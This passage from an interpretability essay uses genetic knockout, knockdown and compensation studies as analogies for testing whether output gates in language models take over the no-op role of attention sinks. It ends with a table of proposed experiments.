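Geneticists also remove parts from systems that can adapt. A *knockout* permanently disables a gene, so the organism develops without it, much as a retrained network learns without a structure. A *knockdown* reduces the amount of a gene's product, often temporarily. This is closer to ablation.

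Knocking down a gene and mutating it can give different results. *Genetic compensation* (El-Brolosy and Stainier, 2017) reviews a 2015 zebrafish study by Rossi and colleagues of the gene *egfl7*. Knocking it down caused severe blood vessel defects, but most fish with a mutated gene had no obvious defects. The mutants produced more of some related proteins, the Emilins, while the knockdown embryos did not.

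The knockdown chemical might have been toxic, so Rossi and colleagues also injected it into the mutants. These fish had minor defects or none, so toxicity couldn't explain the difference. The mutants had compensated for the missing gene.

The same control would work for attention sinks. Llama-2-13B's performance collapsed when Xiao and colleagues dropped the first tokens from its cache. If it collapsed because the sink was gone, dropping the first tokens from a gated model without sinks should do much less harm. If losing the first tokens disrupts any language model, the gated model's performance should get worse too.

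Knockout and knockdown can give different results for reasons other than compensation. *Genetic characterization of candidate ecdysteroid kinases in Drosophila melanogaster* describes a fruit-fly gene, *pkm*, whose knockdown stopped development even though mutants without the gene developed normally. The researchers also carried out the knockdown in mutants, and concluded that it might have stopped development by affecting other genes.

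Finding the replacement is more convincing. *Genetic compensation triggered by actin mutation prevents the muscle damage* reports that zebrafish with a mutation in one actin gene compensated for it, while fish with a knockdown of the gene did not. It also reports that raising the activity of a related gene was enough to make up for the loss. In *Lymphatic Defects in Zebrafish sox18 Mutants Are Exacerbated by Perturbed VEGFC Signaling*, the related gene *sox7* became more active in a vein of *sox18* mutants, but its activity did not rise significantly after a *sox18* knockdown.

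Removing two genes can reveal redundancy that removing one does not, but sometimes two are not enough. Mice have three *Cyclin D* genes and show only minimal defects when any one is missing. According to El-Brolosy and Stainier, when researchers knocked out two, the third became more active, and the mice had minor defects only in tissues where it did not. Similarly, if two structures that carry a function in a neural network are blocked, a third could carry it instead.

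The analogy is limited because, in some animals, the damaged gene or its RNA seems to trigger the compensation, rather than the loss of the protein's function. For example, when researchers restored β-actin to mutant mouse cells, a related gene stayed unusually active. Training has no obvious equivalent, because it changes weights in response to the training loss and settings such as weight decay. So if a network develops a replacement, that is some evidence that the function was useful, whereas extra activity in a related gene might have little to do with whether the cell needs the lost function.

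### 6. Change the task so that the function is unnecessary

If a structure exists to perform a function, it should become rarer when the task no longer requires that function. If it forms just as often, it probably has another cause.

Fesser and colleagues trained a one-head network to output zero for some tokens and copy the others. An attention sink formed even when only 10% of the tokens required a zero, but it formed fastest when about half did. When they required larger outputs for these tokens, the sink became weaker. They also trained a control network on data where practically no token required a zero. It lacked the unusually strong pattern in the query and key weights that they had found in networks with sinks. These results suggest that the need for a no-op (a zero output) caused the sink, at least in this network.

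A short training run can also mislead. In this experiment, sinks took longer to form when no-ops were rare, so someone measuring early might have concluded that the network didn't need them.

The need for no-ops is harder to remove from ordinary language than from a synthetic task. Barbero and colleagues found almost no sinks in models trained on 128-token texts, but shortening the texts changes much more than how often heads should be idle. A synthetic task would also be a cleaner test for gates. If gates close only to produce no-ops, they should stay open in a network that never needs one. If they still close about as often, they must also serve another purpose.

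### What a negative result can establish

One successful intervention can show that a function is present, but to show that it is absent, researchers would have to rule out every possible carrier, which they can't do in a large network. They can only report that they found no sign of it in the carriers they searched, and give the smallest effect their measure could have detected.

Rossi and colleagues' zebrafish *egfl7* mutants appeared to have compensated because their blood vessels looked normal. *Epidermal growth factor-like domain 7 drives brain lymphatic endothelial cell development* later examined a similar mutant whose blood vessels also looked normal, but certain lymphatic cells in its brain failed to form their usual loops. The compensation was incomplete, and researchers could see this only by looking at a different tissue. A language model could similarly keep the same perplexity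 but get worse at a task that nobody tested.

The number of observations also limits the conclusion. If a researcher checks 3,000 independent head updates and none is a no-op, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.1% at the usual 95% confidence level, because the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of observations. Updates from the same text are not independent, so the real limit would be higher. A rate of 0.1% might still matter if those no-ops prevent large errors.

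Before concluding that a gated model has no off switch, researchers could run the same search, as a positive control, on a model with sink logits, where they know what the carrier is. If the search misses the carrier there, its failure to find one in the gated model is very weak evidence that none exists.

### Applying the tests to a gated model without sinks

Suppose a language model with output gates has almost no attention sinks and performs as well as the original. The table lists the result each test should give if the gates took over the no-op, and the result it should give if the no-op disappeared or never mattered.

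| Test | If the gates took over | If the no-op disappeared or never mattered | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count updates below the threshold | About as many as in the original | Far fewer, for single heads and whole layers | Small outputs on average, but no count |
| Find what makes those updates small | Mostly closed gates | Few such updates, or causes other than gates | Gates averaged 0.116, but no breakdown by update |
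| Force closed gates open | Loss rises more than in the control | Loss rises no more than in the control | No reported test |
| Retrain with gates that can't close | Sinks return | Sinks stay rare and the loss is unchanged | The first token kept 45.1% of the attention, against 46.7% without gates |
| Retrain with small updates blocked | Loss rises more than in the control | Loss matches the control | No full test, but normalizing head outputs improved perplexity |
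| Train on a task that needs no no-ops | Gates stay open | Gates close about as often | Tested for sinks in a one-head network, but not for gates |

The tests may give mixed results. If closed gates produce many no-ops but blocking small updates doesn't raise the loss, the function moved even though the task didn't need it. If no-ops seem to be missing but blocking small updates raises the loss, the search probably overlooked a mechanism that produces them.

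For now, relocation is the more likely explanation, mainly because heads still attend to the first token when gates can't close. The improvement from normalizing head outputs is the best reason to doubt that models need the no-op at all. Forcing closed gates open would be a good next test, because it requires only a trained model and could show directly whether the gates block harmful updates.
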